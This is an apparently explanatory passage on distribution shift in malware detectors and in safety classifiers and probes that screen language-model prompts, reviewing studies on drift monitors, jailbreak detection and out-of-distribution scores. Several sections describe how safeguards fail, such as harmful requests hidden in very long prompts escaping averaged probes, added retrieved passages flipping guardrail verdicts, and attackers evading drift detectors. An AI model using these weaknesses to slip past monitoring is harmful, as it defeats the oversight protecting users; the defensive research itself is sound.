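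The choice of packer can also help indicate whether a program is malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues found traces of 13 packers only in malware. If malware writers use a packer much more than honest developers do, recognising it raises the probability that a program is malicious, even though nothing distinguishes the malicious programs from the benign ones that use the same packer. The test with swapped packers shows how badly this signal can fail when packer use changes.

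To tell the programs in the group apart, a security team needs other information, such as a record of what each program does when run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Sandboxing takes more resources, and some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox.

### New features and changed frequencies

Packing is only one cause of drift. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Overkill?*, asked whether malware detectors get worse because new programs contain new features or because the distribution of the old features changes. For example, ransomware might start using a new encryption library, or it might write to many more files than before. A detector that already counts file writes can learn the second change without any new features.

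They used about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021, and compared three versions of a neural network:

- One learned from the first three months of 2015 and never changed.
- One kept the 20,000 features chosen in those three months, but retrained every month on the latest three months of labelled apps.
- One retrained on the same schedule and also chose a new set of 20,000 features each time.

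The unchanged network's F1 fell over the years, while both retrained versions kept a high F1. The two scored almost the same, though the one with fixed features did slightly better in the later years. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the newly chosen features were useful only briefly.

Updating the features made little difference even though the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. Only about 2,100 of the 20,000 fixed features still appeared in any app in the last three months, but these were enough. The result also held with a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with two other kinds of classifier, and on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018.

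The old features still contained enough information to separate malware from benign apps, but the network needed new labels to learn how to use it. New labels would not have helped with fully encrypted files, because the features no longer contained that information.

The experiment assumed that every app used for retraining had a correct label. Adding new features made almost no difference under that assumption, but it improved F1 when Chen and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, the detector that learns from its own predictions. New features may therefore matter more to a security team whose labels are unreliable. In *Data drift in Android malware detection*, Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues (2025) found that particular groups of features cause the drift, but that removing them was not enough for good performance, so a team can't avoid retraining just by choosing more stable features.

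### Why one file rarely shows a changed frequency

A feature that never appeared in the training data is easy to notice in a single file, but a change in how often a feature appears is much harder to detect. Suppose that 10% of malicious apps in the training data request a certain permission, and years later 40% do. Neither requesting the permission nor omitting it would be unusual in either period. A score based on this permission alone would separate new malware from old with an AUROC of only 0.65, even if its designer knew that the permission had become more common.

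A batch of malicious apps would show the change clearly, for the same reason that a batch of prompts shows a rise in the share that are unsafe. Small changes in many features can also add up within one app, but someone building a detector before the changes wouldn't know which combinations it should look for.

Sometimes even a batch of unlabelled apps isn't enough to detect drift. Suppose 10% of all apps are malicious, and a feature appears in 60% of malicious apps and 10% of benign ones, or 15% of apps overall. If it later appears in 15% of both malicious and benign apps, its overall frequency is still 15%, but the probability that an app with this feature is malicious has fallen from 40% to 10%. A test that looks only at this feature's frequency can't detect the change without labels.

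According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, abrupt drift is the easiest to detect, while gradual drift requires methods that use earlier knowledge of the data and the model. A monitor that only compares each month with the previous one may miss a change that is small each month but large over five years.

### Drift in recent collections

Haque and colleagues assembled LAMDA, a collection of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They attribute its drift to developers' changing habits, Android updates and, above all, malware writers' efforts to avoid detection. About 41% of the malicious apps share a family with no other app in the collection, and only ten families appear in every year up to 2024.

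The LightGBM detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an F1 of 97.49% on new apps from those years, 59.48% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.24% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The last figure probably exaggerates the decline, because LAMDA contains only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, but more than 44,000 benign apps from each year. At the detector's average false alarm rate of 1.30%, the benign apps from 2025 would produce about 580 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 23 malicious apps, its F1 for that year would be about 7%.

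The AUROC for separating malware from benign apps, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, fell from 0.996 to 0.741. It then recovered slightly to 0.780 while the share of missed malware, already 50.51% in 2016 and 2017, kept rising. After 2017, the detector did not get worse at ranking apps on average, but more of the malware fell below its threshold. Lowering the threshold might have caught some of it, but with more false alarms.

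In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether information from running the apps would slow the decline. For 858,859 apps, they compared static features with records of what each app did in a sandbox and with features of its call graph (which functions call one another). The table gives LightGBM's F1 in percent for apps from the training period and two later periods.

| Features | Training period | Later | Latest |
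|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Runtime behaviour | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Call graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

Classifiers that used runtime behaviour also declined in performance, so running a program doesn't end drift, even if it reveals what a packer hides. Combining the features seems to help in the latest period, but the bottom row shows the best combination for each period, and a security team would have to choose one in advance.

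Both collections may also leave out some of the most heavily obfuscated apps. Kamol and colleagues kept only apps from which they could extract all three kinds of feature, which reduced the collection from about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. Haque and colleagues discarded apps that their software could not unpack, often because of obfuscation, damage or unusual packaging.

*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) suggests why classifiers depend on features that can change so easily. Mohammed and Zhang trained classifiers on six mixtures of programs from Aghakhani and colleagues' wild dataset. They used a tool called TRUSTEE to build a small decision tree that imitates each classifier, and examined by hand the features that the tree used. They judged that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

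When all the benign programs were unpacked and all the malware was packed, the classifier's most important feature was usually QQSV, a four-letter string left by the compiler, the software that turns source code into a program. The string appeared in about 3,000 of the 4,396 benign programs but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Balancing the training data with packed benign programs removed this shortcut, but the classifier then relied more on another, fragments of digital certificates. In one mixture, one fragment appeared in 2,448 of 3,517 packed benign programs and in only 233 of 4,396 malicious ones. Certificate fragments were still the dominant features when every program was packed.

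A second type of classifier gave similar results. On EMBER, a separate Windows collection, the imitation tree usually relied on a single feature, which differed from run to run. That may be due more to the tree than to the classifier, since a small tree can leave out much of what a classifier uses. The wild dataset comes from a single year, so the experiment doesn't measure drift. But a classifier that relies on compilers and certificates can fail when developers change their tools, even if malware behaves as before.

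### When attackers choose the shift

In most of these tests, researchers measured changes that had already happened or held out a packer they had chosen themselves. *Trident* describes malware detection as a cat-and-mouse game in which malware writers adapt whenever defenders improve their systems. The next shift therefore depends partly on the detector, because malware writers have a reason to look for changes it misses. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that attackers can alter files to evade both a classifier and its drift detector, though a change that evades the classifier doesn't always evade the drift detector.

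Average detection rates are less reassuring when malware writers can choose their packer. Suppose a novelty score detects nine out of ten new packers. If malware writers use all ten equally often, it flags 90% of the newly packed malware. If they all move to the one it misses, it flags none.

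## Watching a safety classifier for shift in its traffic

Among AI systems, a safety classifier is most like a malware detector. It sorts a language model's prompts into safe and unsafe. Its inputs change as users ask new things, and hostile users try jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. The correct labels come late or never, because someone has to read the prompts to assign them.

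Safety classifiers also get worse with time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on prompts from one month of 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Without labels for new prompts, a company can still check whether the classifier's scores are changing.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that does this. The classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference prompts that score at most x, and F_w(x) the same share among the latest w prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

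D = max_x |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

The reference stays fixed, while the window moves forward one prompt at a time.

Suppose the window holds the latest 100 prompts. If 2% of the reference prompts and 20% of the prompts in the window score above 0.5, the gap at x = 0.5 is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, so D is at least 0.18. Replacing one prompt changes F_w(x) by at most 1/100 at any x, so it changes D by at most 0.01. The monitor can therefore detect a trend across many prompts, but a single request for help with a nerve agent can't trigger the alarm unless D was already within 0.01 of the threshold.

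D is rarely zero even when the traffic has not changed, and the monitor checks hundreds of overlapping windows, so the threshold has to allow for chance. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. In a follow-up test on one classifier, this gave thresholds of 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500. If the largest gap in the example were 0.18, the monitor would miss a tenfold rise in high-scoring prompts at either threshold.

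### Eight hundred simulated shifts

Leong tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and two much smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a new kind. The five new kinds were harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o, harmful prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful requests inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with computer-generated suffixes. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 runs. The table shows the average number of new prompts before the alarm.

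| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded, with an average delay of 39.7 prompts for the 100-prompt window. Every shifted stream triggered an alarm, and the other 106 runs failed because the monitor raised an alarm before the shift, on the matching stream, or both.

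After the shift, every prompt in these streams was of the new kind, which is unlikely in real traffic. In a simulation where new prompts made up a constant share of the stream, the KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time, and detection took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts.

Harmless traffic is also more varied than the streams in the main test. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from several sources, including conversations, code and creative writing. On these prompts, the KS monitor's false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similarly mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate hardly changed in one run but reached 100% in another.

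The monitor could have more trouble with real traffic than this test suggests, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. If a chat service became popular with novelists, the monitor might raise an alarm over the sudden increase in fiction.

### A changed mix or lost accuracy

The main limitation of the 800 runs is that Leong compared mostly harmful new prompts with an entirely harmless reference. A perfect classifier would score the new prompts much higher, so D would rise quickly. A classifier that mistook every harmful prompt for a harmless one might produce no change in D. As Leong acknowledges, the alarms therefore show that the mix of prompts changed, not that the classifier became less accurate. In the earlier example, D would be the same whether the 18 extra prompts above 0.5 were correct detections or false alarms.

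Some of the shifts also differed from their descriptions. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only harmless material. The jailbreak condition, which Leong calls "temporal", did not order its prompts by date. Some of the reworded and Singlish prompts were GPT-4o's refusals to rewrite the originals.

A test on embeddings, the lists of numbers inside the classifier that represent each prompt, can detect changes that don't affect the scores. Leong's test, which used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), raised an alarm on all 120 shifted streams. But such a test doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen either. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives four examples from models that make predictions from tables, such as records of credit defaults. MMD, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance all separated the old data from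 the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9, although accuracy had not dropped materially.

Researchers have tried to build alarms that go off only for harmful shifts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes training a second model to estimate the main model's errors. This could avoid many unnecessary alarms, but the second model also learns from old data, so it may miss errors on new kinds of input.

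### Reweighting the calibration prompts

Leong also tested a way to adjust a classifier without new labels after an alarm. It uses conformal prediction, the source of Transcendent's p-values, to give each prompt a set of possible labels. For each calibration prompt with a known label y, the method computes 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier assigns to y. It then sets a threshold q so that about 90% of these values are at or below q. The set for a new prompt includes each label for which 1 − p(label) is at most q. If the set contains both labels or neither, the classifier abstains.

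Coverage is the share of prompts whose right label is in the set. After a shift, it can fall well below 90%. The proposed remedy gives each calibration prompt a weight,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that prompts common in the new traffic count more when the method sets q. With accurate weights, this restores coverage under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same.

To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, and weighted each old prompt by its predicted odds of being new. An old prompt with a 75% estimated probability of being new would get a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Leong limited all weights to between 0.1 and 10.

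For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new prompts perfectly. It estimated that each old prompt had almost no chance of being new, so all their weights fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, apart from a small change that Leong's formula makes to q. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common diagnostic that estimates how many calibration prompts contribute, but it would not reveal this problem. With 300 weights of 0.1, it is 30² / 3 = 300, the highest possible value.

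The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt. When there are more numbers than prompts, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unchanged prompts into groups of 300 and 200. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression assigned 94% of its training prompts to the right group but did no better than guessing on new prompts. DeBERTa's embeddings are the same size and did not cause this problem, so size can't be the whole explanation.

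Leong then used principal component analysis to keep only the 32 directions in which the embeddings varied most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights collapsed for both classifiers. Leong did not measure the recovery on other shifts.

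These gains may have come with many abstentions. Suppose a classifier gives a jailbreak only a 10% probability of being unsafe. The prediction set includes the right label only if q is at least 0.9, but with q = 0.9, every prompt with a probability between 10% and 90% gets both labels, and the classifier abstains. Leong did not measure how often that happened. The calibration prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful. This difference goes beyond covariate shift, so even accurate weights would not have guaranteed 90% coverage.

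### Accuracy in other languages and longer prompts

Finding out whether a shift harms accuracy requires labelled examples. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports tests of several safety classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts. The table shows each classifier's F1 score in percent.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 17.3 |
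| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 50.2 | 44.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 84.9 |

WildGuard was the best of these four in English and by far the worst in Arabic. Its Arabic F1 was 17.3%, which would mean it caught only 9.5% of the harmful Arabic prompts if it raised no false alarms. The other 90.5% would score as safe, so a KS monitor might not respond to them. Counting prompts by language would reveal the change much more reliably.

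PolyGuard's results show that a classifier can do well in all four languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 86.1% for a small multilingual classifier on a test from another source. The paper also reports that some harmless prompts in an English benchmark are labelled as harmful, which makes classifiers appear to miss more harmful prompts than they do.

Long prompts cause a different problem for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces these activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in large amounts of code, creating prompts of up to about a million tokens (word fragments).

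| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token stretch | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
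| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 1,000 tokens score 5 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for an entirely harmless prompt. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this but causes many false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

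Added text can change a safety classifier's verdicts for reasons other than its length. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as safety classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Adding just one passage produced most of the effect. Many chat systems add documents to a user's question in this way, so a classifier tested only on the questions may do worse once deployed.

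Standard tests can miss such weaknesses, as they do for malware detectors. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but fell to 0.912 when the test prompts came from a collection left out of the training data. Several collections contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the collection, much as the Windows classifiers had recognised packers.

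### Updates to the underlying model

A probe can also fail when users behave as before, if a developer updates the language model it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by changing the embeddings of online comments. Their toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. They concluded that monitoring average confidence would not reliably reveal the failure.

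A KS monitor might do better. Confidence in a two-class verdict lies between 0.5 and 1, so if the average falls by 0.12, D between the old and new confidence values must be at least 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. That minimum exceeds a threshold of 0.187 but not one of 0.292.

The simulated updates were probably much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They equate noise of size 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree. But their formula adds this noise separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, for a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. The original embedding has length 1, so the typical rotation is about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse after moving every embedding in the same direction. By their formula, that should change all scores by nearly the same amount and hardly affect the AUROC, so their code may differ from the formula.

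Results from studies of actual model updates are less alarming. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested unchanged probes on two language models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, had little effect, while fine-tuning caused larger declines. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes trained on four base models still worked on later versions, but flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Developers may not need to retrain a probe after every update, but they should test it on labelled prompts.

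### Retraining as jailbreaks change

Piet and colleagues found that their jailbreak detector could keep up with new prompts by retraining every week on its own predictions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining on human labels did. The approach works only if the detector already recognises most new jailbreaks, since otherwise it learns to treat them as safe.

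The data made this easier than it might be in practice. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates according to their popularity on a website and combined them with different harmful requests, so many "new" jailbreaks were old templates with a new request. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

A second system, built for less familiar jailbreaks, tests what a prompt does. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system swaps the request inside it for each of ten other harmful requests and sends the resulting prompts to a language model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the original prompt as a jailbreak. This resembles running a suspicious program in a sandbox. At a false positive rate of 1%, the system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector,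 but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed.

Both systems treat the right label for a prompt as fixed, but developers may expand their definition of unsafe. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed safety classifier that went through six rounds of updates. The paper tests threats that include three new jailbreak techniques and three categories of harm that the classifier had not covered before. Adding a category is a concept shift, so a monitor that examines only the prompts can't detect it.

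## Judging whether a prompt is unfamiliar to a language model

Like a safety classifier, a language model works by classification, but it has many more than two options. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can therefore calculate MSP or the energy score for any prompt, but the results mean something different when many tokens could reasonably come next.

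### When many continuations are good

Suppose a model receives the prompt "My favourite colour is" and assigns a probability of 30% to "blue", 20% to "green", 12% to "red" and the rest to other words. Its MSP is 0.30. For "The sum of 417 and 268 is", it might assign 97% to "685". A threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt about colours, which is very ordinary, and accept the sum, which may never have appeared in the training data. The prompt about colours has a low MSP only because many continuations are good. A strange prompt can also produce a very confident prediction. For example, if a prompt repeats an invented word fifty times, the model will probably assign a high probability to the same word again.

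Energy has the opposite bias to maximum softmax probability (MSP), because it makes a prompt look more familiar when more next tokens are likely. Suppose one token has a logit of 12 after one prompt, ten tokens have a logit of 12 after another, and all other logits are too low to matter. MSP is 1 for the first prompt and 0.1 for the second, so the second looks less familiar. The energies are −12 and −log(10 × e¹²) = −14.3, so by energy the second looks more familiar. Both differences come from the number of likely next tokens and would be the same however common the prompts were.

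### Perplexity and typical sequences

Perplexity extends the same idea from one token to a whole text. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time. The perplexity of the answer measures the model's confidence, much as MSP does. Perplexity can also be calculated on the prompt, where it measures how likely the input is under the model, and this seems closer to what OOD detection requires.

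A likely input isn't necessarily a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads and only one has 1,000, so the number of heads nearly always falls between 550 and 650. A detector that flags only unlikely sequences would never flag 1,000 heads, even though that result is highly atypical.

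A typicality test instead flags a sequence of length n if its likelihood is unusual in either direction:

|−(1/n) log₂ p(x) − H| > ε

Here H is the average information per flip, 0.971 bits for this coin, and ε is the tolerance. A run of 1,000 heads carries only 0.737 bits per flip, so the test flags it. The test can still miss odd sequences, because it reduces each one to a single number. A run of 600 heads followed by 400 tails would pass, because it is exactly as likely as a typical sequence.

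Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the problem occurs in practice. They trained Glow, a model that calculates the likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10 and reported likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, while SVHN's images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way.

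A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but a model trained on house numbers did not show the reverse effect. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference partly by the variances of the two collections. If familiar images spread widely around an average and new ones cluster near it, the new ones can lie where the density is highest. A typicality test would catch the house numbers because their likelihood is unusually high. It would have more trouble detecting CIFAR images with a model trained on ImageNet, which assigned them only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet images.

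### From perplexity to embeddings

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested perplexity on models that summarise or translate. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles and gave it text from five other sources. They compared the perplexity of its summaries with scores based on article embeddings, each the average of the encoder's vectors for all the tokens in an article.

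One of these scores was the Mahalanobis distance from the average BBC article. Another, the relative distance, subtracts the distance from the average page in a broad collection of web text:

relative distance = distance from BBC articles − distance from web text

An article that is unusual by any standard has a large value for both terms, so only its difference from BBC articles in particular remains. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell BBC articles from web text. The table shows the AUROC.

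| New text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. One reason may be a common failure in which the model's whole summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict, so it may well have low perplexity even though it is useless as a summary.

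The embedding scores did much better, but the two best ones used web text as an example of unfamiliar text. When Ren and colleagues tested a translation model on legal text, however, no score reached an AUROC above 0.511 (0.5 is chance), perhaps because legal text shared more of its words with the training data than the other test collections did.

Perplexity predicted summary quality reasonably well for familiar articles. For unfamiliar ones, combining it with an embedding score worked much better than using it alone.

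Later work applied embedding scores to larger models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found that a simple score based on the angle between embeddings outperformed the other detectors they tried.

### What averaging hides

Averaging a text's token representations can hide what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while new texts have one near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a score based only on the average cannot reliably separate them.

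Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives more weight to tokens that resemble a learned vector w:

pooled vector = Σ_s a_s z_s, with a_s = exp(β z_s·w) / Σ_r exp(β z_r·w)

where z_s is the vector for token s and β controls how strongly the weights differ. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). The new text's tokens get equal weights, so its pooled vector stays at (0, 0). The full method learns many such vectors and adds up the squared differences from the training data. With β = 0 and enough vectors, it reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

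Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with four of the five sources. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar texts, attention pooling missed an average of 4.7% of new texts, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 63.2% for perplexity. On translation, attention pooling also had the lowest average miss rate, but it still missed 70.4% of new texts, compared with 77.1% for perplexity.

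They suggest that perplexity was more competitive on translation because a sentence has few correct translations, while an article has many good summaries. This fits the contrast between the sum and the favourite colour, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about perplexity on translation. On text about information technology, Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.913, while Ren and colleagues measured 0.343, which is worse than guessing. Both used the same model design and training collection, but Ren and colleagues trained for 20 times as many steps, so details of training can apparently make a large difference to how well perplexity works.

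### Modelling typical safe prompts

The methods described so far detect unfamiliar text, whether or not it is harmful. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use novelty as a sign of harm. Their method, T3, learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags anything that differs too much from them. It needs no harmful examples, so in principle it could catch previously unseen attacks. Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have to depart from ordinary language to work.

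T3 embeds each prompt with three separate models and calculates four nearest-neighbour measures for each model. Two measures use a ball around each harmless reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. One records whether any ball contains the new prompt, and the other counts how many do. The remaining two measures use a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, and count the reference prompts inside it. A standard outlier detector, such as a one-class SVM, then learns which combinations of the resulting 12 numbers are normal.

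The main results that Ganguly and colleagues report for T3 must be the share of harmful prompts it misses, presumably with a threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts. They describe the figures as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. But one result, from a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, was 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 and not a whole number out of 1,500. The table gives some of these miss rates in percent, for the SVM version of T3. Its last column shows the best result among the safety classifiers and moderation services they tested.

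| Harmful text | Energy | Mahalanobis | T3 | Best safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 93.6 | 96.5 | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 92.4 | 97.7 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 98.3 | 99.8 | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 96.0 | 99.0 | 58.5 | 36.0 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 96.3 | 99.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 |

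The older scores are almost useless here. On AdvBench, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so harmful requests usually lay closer to the centre of the safe prompts than other safe prompts did. A short, clearly worded request for something dangerous can be very typical English.

Differences in writing style may explain much of T3's success in its best results. The safe prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, while the offensive texts were tweets, so a detector could do well by recognising tweets. The multilingual tests have a similar weakness. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 on harmful prompts in 14 languages after learning from safe prompts that Ganguly and colleagues describe as English. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also catch the harmful Japanese prompts. To show that T3 recognises harm, the test would need harmless prompts in each language.

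A fairer test trained T3 on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and also used such prompts as the safe half of the test data. T3's SVM version missed 25.2% of the toxic prompts and another version missed 22.2%, while Llama Guard 3 missed 14.8%. When the "safe" examples were full of profanity, no method did much better than guessing.

The results also depend on which other prompts arrive at the same time, because two of the four measures use neighbours from the test set. If a thousand similar insults arrive together, each has close neighbours, so its ball is too small to contain a harmless reference prompt. The ball around a single insult among ordinary questions extends to those questions and may contain reference prompts as well. Without these two measures, the miss rate on four collections was between 21% and 35%, compared with at most 1.6% for the full method. A company that scores prompts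 one at a time would probably see a miss rate closer to the higher range.

### Counting features inside the model

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look for unfamiliarity in the language model's own activations. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to describe each activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. An unusual input should need more features, or rarer ones, and the description should fit less well. Their score adds up both effects:

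F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, s is the usual reconstruction error, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, while one active half the time adds nothing. (Suresh and colleagues call this an energy score, but it has no connection to the energy of the logits.)

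The researchers first needed inputs that were certainly new to the model, so they trained a small language model from scratch on simple children's stories with no spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. When 20% of the words had a typo, the SAE score separated these stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for the entropy of the model's predictions. With typos in 80% of the words, the AUROCs were 0.999, 0.982 and 0.784, respectively.

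The score also helped choose texts for retraining, much as malware teams choose apps to label. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring tenth of the altered stories gave a final loss about 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth. Choosing texts by Mahalanobis distance instead gave about half that gain.

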